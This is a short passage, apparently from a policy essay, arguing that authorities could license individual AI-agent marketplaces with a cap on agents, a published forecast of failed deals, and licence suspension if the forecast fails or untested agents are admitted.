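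That objection is strong against approving a model for every possible use, but much weaker against approving a particular service. An authority could license a marketplace for a limited number of agents, as the EU limits registrations of automated vehicles, and require the operator to publish a forecast of failed deals before opening. If the forecast proved accurate, the operator could apply to admit more agents. If the forecast proved inaccurate, or if the operator admitted updated agents without testing them, the authority could suspend the licence. The limit on agents would also reduce the damage from a market-wide collapse, which no forecast of individual deals would reveal.
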